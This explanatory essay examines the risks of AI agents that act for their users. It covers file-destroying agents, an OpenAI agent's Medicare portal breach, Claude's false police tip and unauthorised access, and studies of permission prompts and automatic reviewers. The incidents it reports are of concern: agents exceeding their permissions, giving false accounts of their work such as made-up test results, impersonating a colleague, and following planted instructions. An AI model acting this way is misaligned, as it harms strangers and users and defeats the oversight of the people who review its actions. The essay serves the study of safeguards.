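To estimate how much was at stake, Stein matched each program to an occupation and used scores from a US Department of Labor survey, in which workers report how their decisions usually affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances. Most action programs matched occupations with middling scores, such as looking after computer systems. This is unsurprising, since two thirds of all the programs are for software development and other computing work.

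Finance was the main exception, with far more action programs than expected for such a high-stakes field. The number of packages that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Some transfer cryptocurrency, which is harder to get back than an ordinary bank payment. Stein also found packages for filing taxes, managing medication and navigating drones. In high-stakes occupations, the programs usually did the less risky parts of the job. For example, medical programs processed images but didn't authorise prescriptions.

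This method rates jobs rather than actions. A systems administrator's work gets a middling score, but an agent doing that work could delete the only copy of a company's accounts. Stein suggests that later studies could classify actions by whether anyone can reverse them.

### Damage to users' own files

Programmers were among the first to let agents act on their computers, so there are more public reports of mistakes in programming than in most other work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. The paper leaves out repeat reports of the same event and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

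Of the reports, 158 described confirmed harm by an agent. Another 49 demonstrated how an attacker could cause harm, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had any effect. In the first two groups, agents overwrote files in 44 per cent of cases, deleted them in 39 per cent and leaked passwords or other secrets in 17 per cent. In 42 per cent, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on.

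Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in the language model, the software around it and the user's review, and a single report could have more than one cause. The model was a cause in 168 reports, most often because it chose a wrong action. One agent tried to delete a file named "~". That character also stands for the user's home folder, which holds most of a person's documents, so the agent deleted that folder instead.

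In 56 reports, the model didn't follow the user's instructions. Sometimes it ignored them, but in 28 cases the software had removed the instructions from the text the model was working from when shortening the record of a long session. A better model alone wouldn't solve that problem. In 21 reports, the model followed instructions that an attacker had planted in something it read, such as a web page.

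The software around the model contributed to 218 reports, either because its safeguards failed or because its rules didn't suit the task. Strict rules can block legitimate work, which tempts people to turn them off. One user switched off deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

User review played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, a setting some programmers call "YOLO mode", for "you only live once". In 31, the agent asked for permission but didn't say what would happen to the files, and six reports involved both. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script.

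Where the reports said whether the user could recover the files, 31 per cent of cases were easy to put right and 29 per cent took considerable work, such as restoring backups. In the other 40 per cent, some or all of the loss was permanent. Restoring a file doesn't undo a leak of secrets, because anyone who saw them still knows them.

People could not rely on the agent to report the harm. Where the reports described its reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 per cent of cases, recognised the harm and apologised in 21 per cent, and gave a false account in 11 per cent, for instance by making up test results. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

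A true report of success can also mislead. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to remove an error message that appears whenever customers download an invoice. If the agent deletes the part of the program that makes invoices, the message disappears. The agent can truthfully report that the error is gone, but the programmer may not learn that the program can no longer make invoices until a customer asks for one.

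### Why the reports can't give a rate

Like the news reports of satellite navigation accidents, the 290 reports can't show how often mistakes happen. Coding agents have millions of users, and nobody has counted the sessions that went well.

They also can't show how much riskier it is to let an agent act without asking. Automatic approval was involved in 80 of the reports, or 28 per cent, but Zhong and colleagues had no way to find out what share of all sessions used it. If the share was also 28 per cent, these sessions produced no more than their share of reports, but if it was only 5 per cent, they produced more than five times their share.

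Where the reports included when users noticed the harm, 83 per cent noticed immediately and 10 per cent noticed later. In the remaining cases, the affected user never noticed, and security researchers made the report. These figures need even more care because people can't report damage they haven't seen, so the true share that goes unnoticed could be much larger.

Zhong and colleagues also built a system that sets an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. They tried it on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. Like Claude Code's snapshots, though, the system covers only files on the user's own computer.

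### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that provides statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent's task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare website, which belongs to the agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

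Nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released in November, show how slowly the news travelled. The last date in this table comes from press reports at the time:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | 54 |
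| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office finds out | 92 |
| 24 September | The public finds out | 97 |

OpenAI discovered the breach by reviewing billions of test and training runs. It had a written record of what had happened by 12 August at the latest, but took another four weeks to tell the Australians. It emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff found the message in a daily check almost 36 hours later. A faster search would have shortened only the time it took to discover the breach.

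In the email, OpenAI said the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said nobody believed at that stage that the agent had reached personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). But *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the incident might also have compromised three other government systems. Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure.

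The known damage to the portal was therefore slight, but people who had never used the agent had to respond to the incident. Security staff spent days investigating, some working overnight, and the government set up a taskforce and a review.

Checking the agent's answer might not have revealed the breach. If the agent had produced an accurate table of Australian medical spending, a reader could have checked every figure against official statistics without learning how the agent had obtained them. This hardly matters with a calculator, because the office manager only wants a correct total and the machine does nothing else while calculating it. But an agent can do harm at any step, including steps that contribute nothing to its answer.

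### A false tip in Philadelphia

A month after the Medicare breach, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, one of those pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips about open homicide cases. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled out a form indicating that it might have information about one of the murders.

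The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October, a date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They searched the website's records and found the tip, which had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

The harm was again small, this time because the police's system marked the tip as spam, which kept it from investigators. Anthropic had no part in that safeguard. Without it, a detective might have spent hours on the tip, or told a victim's family that someone had come forward. The police said companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement, and they also objected to the delay (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*).

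The tip would have been a harmless exercise if the model had only written it, as a chatbot would, but the model also submitted the form, which made the tip a statement to the police. Fortune describes a second case in which an Anthropic model was supposed to stop before submitting forms on a government website but submitted them anyway.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases like these, along with others in which Claude ran commands on outside servers or reached restricted data. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact". It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but leaving out the names makes it hard for anyone else to judge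 how serious the cases were.

### Looking for mistakes in the records

The Philadelphia police had the false tip all along but no reason to think a machine had sent it. Anthropic could connect the tip to the machine, but first it had to find one form among an enormous number of test runs.

An earlier search shows the size of that job. In July Anthropic looked through about 141,000 transcripts, records of what a model wrote and did during a test, for hacking tests in which the model might have reached the internet by accident. It found three cases where Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had set up the tests incorrectly and the connection was real.

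The first search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while preparing material for an outside organisation, and found a fourth case, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

If a person had spent one minute on each of those 9.2 million transcripts, the review would have taken about 77 working years, so Anthropic had little choice but to use an AI system to look for other AI systems' mistakes. The wider search found all four known cases again, which is reassuring because it shows that the method can detect cases like them. It is weaker evidence that the method can detect kinds of mistakes that neither Anthropic nor Claude looked for.

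Sometimes people see a sign of trouble in time but don't realise what it means. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, an American congressman, refers to another incident at OpenAI. According to the letter, OpenAI has acknowledged that one of its teams noticed unauthorised communication by its models in late May, but that its significance was not passed on. Similarly, Knight Capital's staff received the 97 emails but did not read them.

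Researchers find mistakes more reliably when they run a fixed number of tests and read every record, and they can also work out how often the mistakes occur. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses 43 runs of a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, an AI model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of them, or 21 per cent, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. But the institute had given it internet access, switched off its usual safeguards against hacking and set it a hacking task, so the rate is a poor guide to how often an agent would cause harm in an everyday task such as booking a restaurant.

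### When the user isn't the one who pays

Relying on calculators and maps can also harm other people. A wrong total can leave a worker underpaid, and a lorry driver who follows bad directions to a low bridge may get stuck and block the road. But a person has to pay the wages or drive the lorry, and that person is often able to see the result, as the driver is when the lorry gets stuck.

Someone who delegates to an agent may see only its final message. Suppose the tenant's agent does email the boiler company to cancel her service contract. The agent reports, correctly, that she will now pay £15 less a month. The cancellation is in her sent mail and the company's records, but she has little reason to check either. Her landlord will bear the loss if he owns the boiler and has to pay for repairs.

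This complicates the rule for when a check is worth making. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the agent cancels the contract, which would cost the landlord £400. Checking the sent mail would take £2 of the tenant's time and catch the mistake nine times in ten. The check is worth £18 to the landlord (0.05 × 0.9 × £400), but nothing to the tenant unless the landlord can make her pay for his loss. If she considers only her own losses, she will skip the check, even though it is worth nine times its cost.

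The law can change that calculation by making her, or the company that runs the agent, responsible for the damage. But the landlord would first have to discover that an agent had cancelled the contract and find out whose it was. Stein notes that websites built for people often can't distinguish an agent from a human visitor, and that some researchers have proposed giving agents identifying marks. With such a mark on the Philadelphia form, the police could have known in July that a machine had filled it in.

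The Medicare breach and the false tip both happened while companies were running their own models internally, in the Medicare case without the usual safeguards. They show that an agent can affect strangers without anyone noticing for months, but not how often this happens when members of the public use agents. A member of the public has far fewer records to search than OpenAI or Anthropic and could read through a single session in an evening, but she has no security team to tell her that she should.

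## Whether approving each action gives the user a real check

People can require agents to get permission before acting. Before emailing the boiler company, the tenant's agent could show her a permission prompt, which asks her to allow that particular action. If she refuses, her service contract stays in force. This safeguard is the basis of the simplest objection to the claim that agents differ in kind from older aids. If the agent can't act without her consent, it seems to be a tool again, like a map that suggests a turn.

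The objection is right that an approval prompt comes before the action. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 ask users to approve actions as the agent works. In the rule for when a check is worth making, asking first keeps L, the loss the user can still prevent, at its full size. But the value of the check also depends on d, the chance that she notices the mistake. The automation experiments give some reason to worry that d is low, since people who left decisions to a machine sometimes lost track of what it was doing.

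### What users do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined logs of Claude Code from a time when the agent asked for approval before each action by default. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. In the study, a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent.

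One reading is that people become less careful. Someone who turns off the prompts can no longer refuse an action before it takes effect, and it may already have done harm by the time she interrupts. Anthropic favours the other reading, that experienced users direct their attention to where it is more useful. A programmer might sensibly let the agent edit files she can restore, and step in when she sees that it isn't doing what she meant.

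The logs are inconclusive. A user who approves each action has less need to interrupt the agent, because she can stop it by refusing an action. Interruptions may therefore have risen partly because users turned off the approval prompts. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input from them. And the study included only people who had signed up in roughly the previous five months, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day and may have been an unusual user from the start.

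Many interruptions had nothing to do with catching a harmful action. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped the agent because they had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. Researchers can't measure how well people review an agent's requests without knowing which requests were bad.

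### One dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default for many Claude Code users and published a comparison with manual approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts and suggests that many click by reflex.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A perfect reviewer would refuse those 10 and approve the other 99 per cent. A reviewer who refused 30 requests at random would approve only 97 per cent, but would probably let all 10 harmful ones through.

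Anthropic therefore tested people on requests that it knew were bad. It hired 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to do coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 14 per cent. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a language model that classifies actions as safe or risky, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The published figures imply this breakdown:

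| | Automatic reviewer blocked it | Automatic reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' judgement to the automatic review would have stopped only six more commands.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Suppose one command in 1,000 would cause £2,000 of damage, and glancing at a prompt takes 15p worth of a developer's time. If the glance catches 17 per cent of dangerous commands, it is worth 0.001 × 0.17 × £2,000, or 34p. At 5 per cent it is worth 10p, which is less than it costs. Reading closely enough to catch 90 per cent would be worth £1.80 a prompt, but spending a minute on each of several hundred prompts would take up most of the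 developer's day.

The test has limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer might look harder at a command that could wipe out her own work. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. The experimenters also chose clearly dangerous commands, which are probably the easiest for an automatic reviewer to recognise.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a trial of an automatic reviewer on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. The reviewer missed 17 per cent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change may not mean that it can overwrite the record of earlier versions.

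A check shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of its actions, and the automatic reviewer meets that one requirement. It sees the user's messages and the agent's requests but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve something. The two might still miss some of the same problems, since both are language models from the same company.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of automatically reviewed ones. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because it covers only flagged sessions and users chose their own settings.

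Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in the result, but a gap between 143 and 937 is too large to be explained by details of the set-up. People who review prompts as these testers did get very little protection from them. The result is not an argument against careful review. Anthropic still recommends manual review of high-stakes changes to live systems, and it acknowledged in an earlier account that automatic review may be worse than manual review for someone who reads every request closely.

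### How people decide

Many people admit that they don't read every permission request closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, followed by a survey of 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. One interviewee explained, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

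Users don't treat all requests alike. In the survey, 77 per cent said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent at requests they didn't expect. This supports the idea that users save their attention for the requests that need it. But 34 per cent said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee described reading nothing when a deadline was three hours away. These are self-reports, so they may overstate how careful users are.

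Salerno and colleagues warn software designers against treating repeated approval as a preference. If a user has clicked "allow" forty times, a program that learns from her choices might infer that she wants it to stop asking, even if she was only tired or in a hurry. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 of its 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. The paper's design limits what such a click permits, for example to one folder.

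People might do better if they decided what to allow beforehand, when no action was waiting for their approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant as it took 18 actions over a day that included a trip to the airport. Eleven of the actions were necessary, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

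The first group approved each action. In the second group, a language model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| How people controlled the assistant | People | Unrequested actions blocked | Average number of prompts | Average time spent |
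|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 60 per cent | 18 | 142 seconds |
| Decided what a model passed on | 44 | 54 per cent | 10 | 120 seconds |
| Wrote rules first | 35 | 40 per cent | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the prompt appeared, and then they usually approved the action. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. A "never" rule for private data would not have blocked any necessary actions, since none of them involved private data, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for it.

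Bringing an action to someone's attention may not be enough. In the second group, the model had passed all seven unrequested actions to the user, and people approved them 46 per cent of the time.

Some of those approvals may have been reasonable. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which the task didn't call for but many travellers would welcome. Of the 34 people asked to approve every action, only 7 allowed a public post saying that the user was away. Participants had nothing real at stake. Yan also later recruited extra people for the third group alone, which weakens the comparison, though the original random sample gave a similar result. Only the difference between the first and third groups remained reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.

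Yan's participants stopped a far larger share of bad requests than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the recipient or the amount, and more than a third of the actions warranted questioning. The testers saw technical commands, and only one of them was a planted danger. Either difference may have contributed, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell which did. Participants in Yan's three groups felt about equally in control, although they were not equally protected.

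Users may also be wrong about which actions an agent will ask them to approve. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even when set to "Needs approval". The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user couldn't make it ask every time. They could find no permission settings for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode used. In general, they found that these products either prompted users repeatedly or used automatic review that users could neither see into nor adjust much. Companies change such products often, so these faults may not last.

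Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 research proposals for better permission systems. The recurring aims are to spare the user effort, define rules precisely, and enforce those rules with ordinary code instead of a language model's judgement. None of the proposals fully achieves all three.

### What a prompt leaves out

A user who reads every word of a prompt can still approve the wrong thing, because prompts often show a command without its effects, as with the setup script that Zhong and colleagues describe. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did something else.

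A series of harmless steps can also add up to something the user has forbidden. Suppose the tenant tells her agent to spend no more than £100 on draught-proofing, and it asks to buy ten items at £15 each. Each request is within the limit, but the seventh takes the total to £105. To catch that, she has to keep a running total, or the approval prompt has to show one.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that is harder to spot. A user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Misleading text in a supplier's note causes the agent to copy the individual invoices into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file's name is unremarkable. The request is wrong only because the report contains the individual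 invoices, which the agent added several steps earlier.

To find out what would help, Hossain and colleagues kept the requests the same and changed only the screen.

Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions, using one of four screens. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third added the user's original instructions and a full chronological record of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected the relevant ones to explain the consequence, for example that the attachment came from individual invoices and would now go to the auditor.

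| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0 per cent | 91.7 per cent | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3 per cent | 90.0 per cent | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full record | 32.5 per cent | 87.5 per cent | 38.6 seconds |
| Instructions and consequence | 24.2 per cent | 85.8 per cent | 33.2 seconds |

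Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people per screen, the study was too small to establish that. After statistical adjustment, harmful approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the last screen than with the third, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. In the hardest cases, where the problem depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 out of 30 with either screen.

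Half of the requests in this study were harmful, so the volunteers had good reason to stay suspicious. A real user might see hundreds of harmless requests before a harmful one. Better prompts also take longer to read. At the typical speeds in the table, 100 decisions would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the statement of consequences.

The reliability of a statement of consequences depends on the records behind it. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from without relying on the agent's account. It detected 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. When they let it block actions automatically, the number of runs in which one agent carried out harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, and the number of legitimate tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100. The monitor detected fewer violations when some of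 its records were missing, as they might be when an agent uses outside services.

Refusing a request is similarly limited, because a refusal covers only one step. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests, then watched the agent carry on by another route and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his or her wishes. If the tenant refuses to let her agent email the boiler company, it might try to cancel the contract on the company's website. She may have objected to the cancellation itself, but she has only told the agent not to send that email.

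### Mistakes over a hundred steps

Long tasks make these difficulties worse. Anthropic reports that the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, although a typical turn still took about 45 seconds.

Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake at each of 100 steps, and a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at any other. The chance of getting all 100 steps right is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The chance of at least one mistake passes 50 per cent at the 69th step and reaches about 63 per cent by the 100th. To have a 90 per cent chance of getting all 100 steps right, the agent could make a mistake only about once in 1,000 steps.

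Approval reduces this risk only as far as the user recognises mistakes. Suppose she reviews every step and stops 14 per cent of the mistakes, the same share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped, and the agent then redoes those steps correctly. The chance that at least one mistake gets through falls from 63 to 58 per cent. If she stopped 89 per cent, it would fall to about 10 per cent. Both figures are only illustrations, because ordinary mistakes may be harder to recognise than dangerous commands.

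In practice, an agent's steps aren't independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes models that become more likely to make mistakes once they have made one. It estimates that between 20 and 48 per cent of failures on three sets of test tasks followed something like this pattern, but notes that whether a step was correct is partly a matter of judgement.

How this affects the 63 per cent depends on what the 1 per cent measures. If it is the chance of a first mistake at each step, the figure is still 63 per cent, because later mistakes only add to tasks that already have one. If it is an average over all steps, including those after something has gone wrong, 63 per cent is too high, because the mistakes are concentrated in fewer tasks. For example, if mistakes always came in runs of ten, an average of one mistake per task would leave about nine tasks in ten with none. *The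 Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that independence between mistakes is a useful starting assumption but not an established law, and that long tasks tend either to go fine or to go badly wrong.

The calculation also treats mistakes the agent later corrects the same as those it doesn't. For example, an agent that misspells a file name may see an error message and try again. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that teams of agents successfully corrected few mistakes in 95 failed runs. The first fault typically appeared less than a fifth of the way through a run. In 72 per cent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those, no agent acted on it. Since the paper examined only failures, it can't show how often agents recover. Its findings also depend on a language model, Claude, which read the records and classified the faults.

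The same paper describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A user who had to approve each action could have stopped the agent when it asked to rename the account, but would have had nothing to refuse after the message was sent.

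### Fewer and larger decisions

If users can't give proper attention to 100 prompts, they might do better with a few decisions that each cover more. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of these plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Users evidently read the plans and have opinions about them, but the rejection rate doesn't measure how many dangers they catch, since someone may reject a safe plan because she wants a different design.

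A plan shows how the steps fit together, so the tenant could see "cancel the service contract" in it before the agent did anything. But the agent may depart from the plan as it works, and she would then need another check.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out when such checks save time. They first watched eight people use agents that presented their work only at the end. When something was wrong, people usually looked through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake, corrected it, and waited while the agent redid everything after it. Seven of the eight disliked waiting until the end, but one said "I'd rather do it myself" about checking every step.

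Suppose a task has ten steps, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of a mistake. A user who checks only at the end has a 40 per cent chance of finding something wrong and may have to search all ten steps. If she also checks halfway, she has about a 23 per cent chance of finding a mistake in the first half, and would have at most five steps to search and redo. Zhou and colleagues model the trade-off between that saving and the time each extra check takes.

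The researchers tested the model's schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents doing three kinds of task. Checks at intermediate points cut the average time by 13.5 per cent compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The researchers had fixed the agents' speed and accuracy in advance, and the tasks had clear right and wrong results. In the model, they also assumed that the agent can redo any step, which is true of editing a picture but not of sending an email.

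Irreversible actions have to be checked before the agent takes them, whatever the schedule. There may be few enough for a person to manage. Anthropic estimated from its logs that 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public interface for developers appeared irreversible, or about one in a task of 100 steps. The estimate relies on Claude's classification of separate actions and could be well off, but the user would have time to read even five such prompts. One would be for sending the report to the auditor, and the user would still need to see what was in the file.

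## What a person who delegates to an agent needs to understand

A user who reads every request to approve an irreversible action still has to recognise a bad one. There are at least three plausible views of what she needs to understand to do that. The first is that agents require more understanding than older aids, because their mistakes take effect. The second is that they require less, since people already delegate to employees, pilots and doctors whose work they can't follow. The third is that users need a different kind of understanding, which covers the goal, the limits they have set, what they can undo, and the signs that something is wrong.

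### A trip to a meeting

Suppose a consultant in London has a meeting in Madrid on Thursday 11 March. She could plan the trip with a note of the address, a calculator and a navigation app, then buy the tickets herself. Or she could ask an agent to book all of it.

| Aid | Possible mistake | How she can check | What she has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note of the address | Number 16 instead of 61 | Compare it with the invitation | Which of the client's offices is holding the meeting |
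| Sum of the costs | A £90 hotel typed as £900 | Add up rounded prices | Roughly what flights and hotels cost |
| Route from the airport | A journey that takes too long | Look at the whole route and its alternatives | Where she will land and when the meeting starts |
| Agent that books the trip | A ticket for the wrong date | Compare the date with the invitation before the agent pays | All of the above, what the agent may do without asking, and which purchases she can't reverse |

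A person who uses writing, a calculator and a map sees each result separately before she spends any money. An agent may look up the address, add up the costs, choose the route and then buy a ticket, and she may see only the confirmation. A mistake in any of the earlier steps can lead to a bad purchase.

Suppose the ticket costs £400, is non-refundable and has a 2 per cent chance of being for the wrong date. A check that catches 90 per cent of errors before the agent pays saves her an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × £400, or £7.20. Comparing two dates takes a few seconds, so the check is worth making. After the agent has paid, the same check can't recover any of the £400. It can only show her that she needs to buy a second ticket.

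This partly supports the view that agents call for more understanding, because the consultant has to think of more things in advance. With a navigation app, she can find out about a closed street when she reaches it, but she has to consider the refund rules before the agent pays. She doesn't need to know much more about the machine, though. She wouldn't learn from a course on language models that the meeting is on the 11th, or that cheap flights are often non-refundable. Knowing how agents tend to go wrong would help a little, for instance that one might read "11/3" in the American order, as 3 November.

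As a general rule, though, the view fails, since a passenger in a driverless taxi needs to know very little.

### Three grounds for trust

People rarely understand a complicated machine completely, so they have to decide how far to trust it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on how people make that decision. It distinguishes three grounds for trust: how well the machine has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. Someone who trusts a machine more than its abilities justify will rely on it when she shouldn't, while too little trust will leave her doing work she could have delegated. Lee and See therefore advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

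A person who delegates to an agent needs to judge how far to trust it on each kind of task. In experiments that Lee and See describe, a fault in one automatic controller reduced operators' trust in that controller but not in similar ones that worked independently. The consultant might likewise trust an agent to find flights but not to interpret an airline's refund rules. She has less evidence to judge by than those operators, however, because the same language model does both jobs and nothing on the screen shows which tasks it can do well.

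Of the reasons to trust an agent, its past performance is the easiest for a user to judge. Suppose the agent has booked 100 return flights within Europe for the consultant without a mistake. If it got 3 per cent of such bookings wrong, it would have only about a one in 20 chance of a record that good, so she has fairly strong evidence that its error rate on these bookings is below 3 per cent. Then she asks it to get her to a meeting in Tokyo. Flights from London to Tokyo usually land the day after they leave, so a flight that left on the day of the meeting would get her there too late. None of the 100 bookings tested whether the agent allows for this.

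A human assistant's record would tell the consultant more than an AI agent's does. Someone who has never made a mistake with European flights has probably learned to read a timetable carefully and to ask when unsure, and those habits carry over to a trip to Tokyo. An agent's skills may not carry over in the same way. Its record also includes only the mistakes that the consultant noticed, and it may belong to an older model if the company has since put a new one behind the same name. Lee and See report that people who start with a reliable machine tend to keep trusting it when its reliability declines, so she might be slow to notice the change.

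Knowing how a machine works gives people more reason to trust a calculator than an agent. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be preferable because people can understand it, but nobody can offer users a language model that simple. Users can still learn about the software around the model, including whether the agent can make payments and when it has to ask for permission. This is probably the most useful thing to know about how an agent works.

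The last ground, what designers built the machine to do, is some help with a program made only to book travel, but very little with a general-purpose agent, which its makers offer for almost any task on a computer.

People also trust machines for reasons unrelated to any of these grounds. Lee and See cite a survey of more than 1,400 people, who found websites more credible if they responded quickly, listed a physical address and included photographs of the organisation. In another study, pilots were more likely to follow a system's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. A neat itinerary with a photograph of the hotel might reassure the consultant in the same way, even if it has the wrong date.

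### Employees, pilots and doctors

Airline passengers can't tell whether the pilot has set the controls correctly, and most patients can't check a diagnosis. They can still rely on these experts because other people have the understanding they lack and good reasons to use it. Examiners have tested the pilot, a second pilot is watching, and investigators study serious accidents. The pilot would also be in danger in a crash. Someone who uses an AI agent may need to understand more than a passenger does if the agent lacks similar safeguards.

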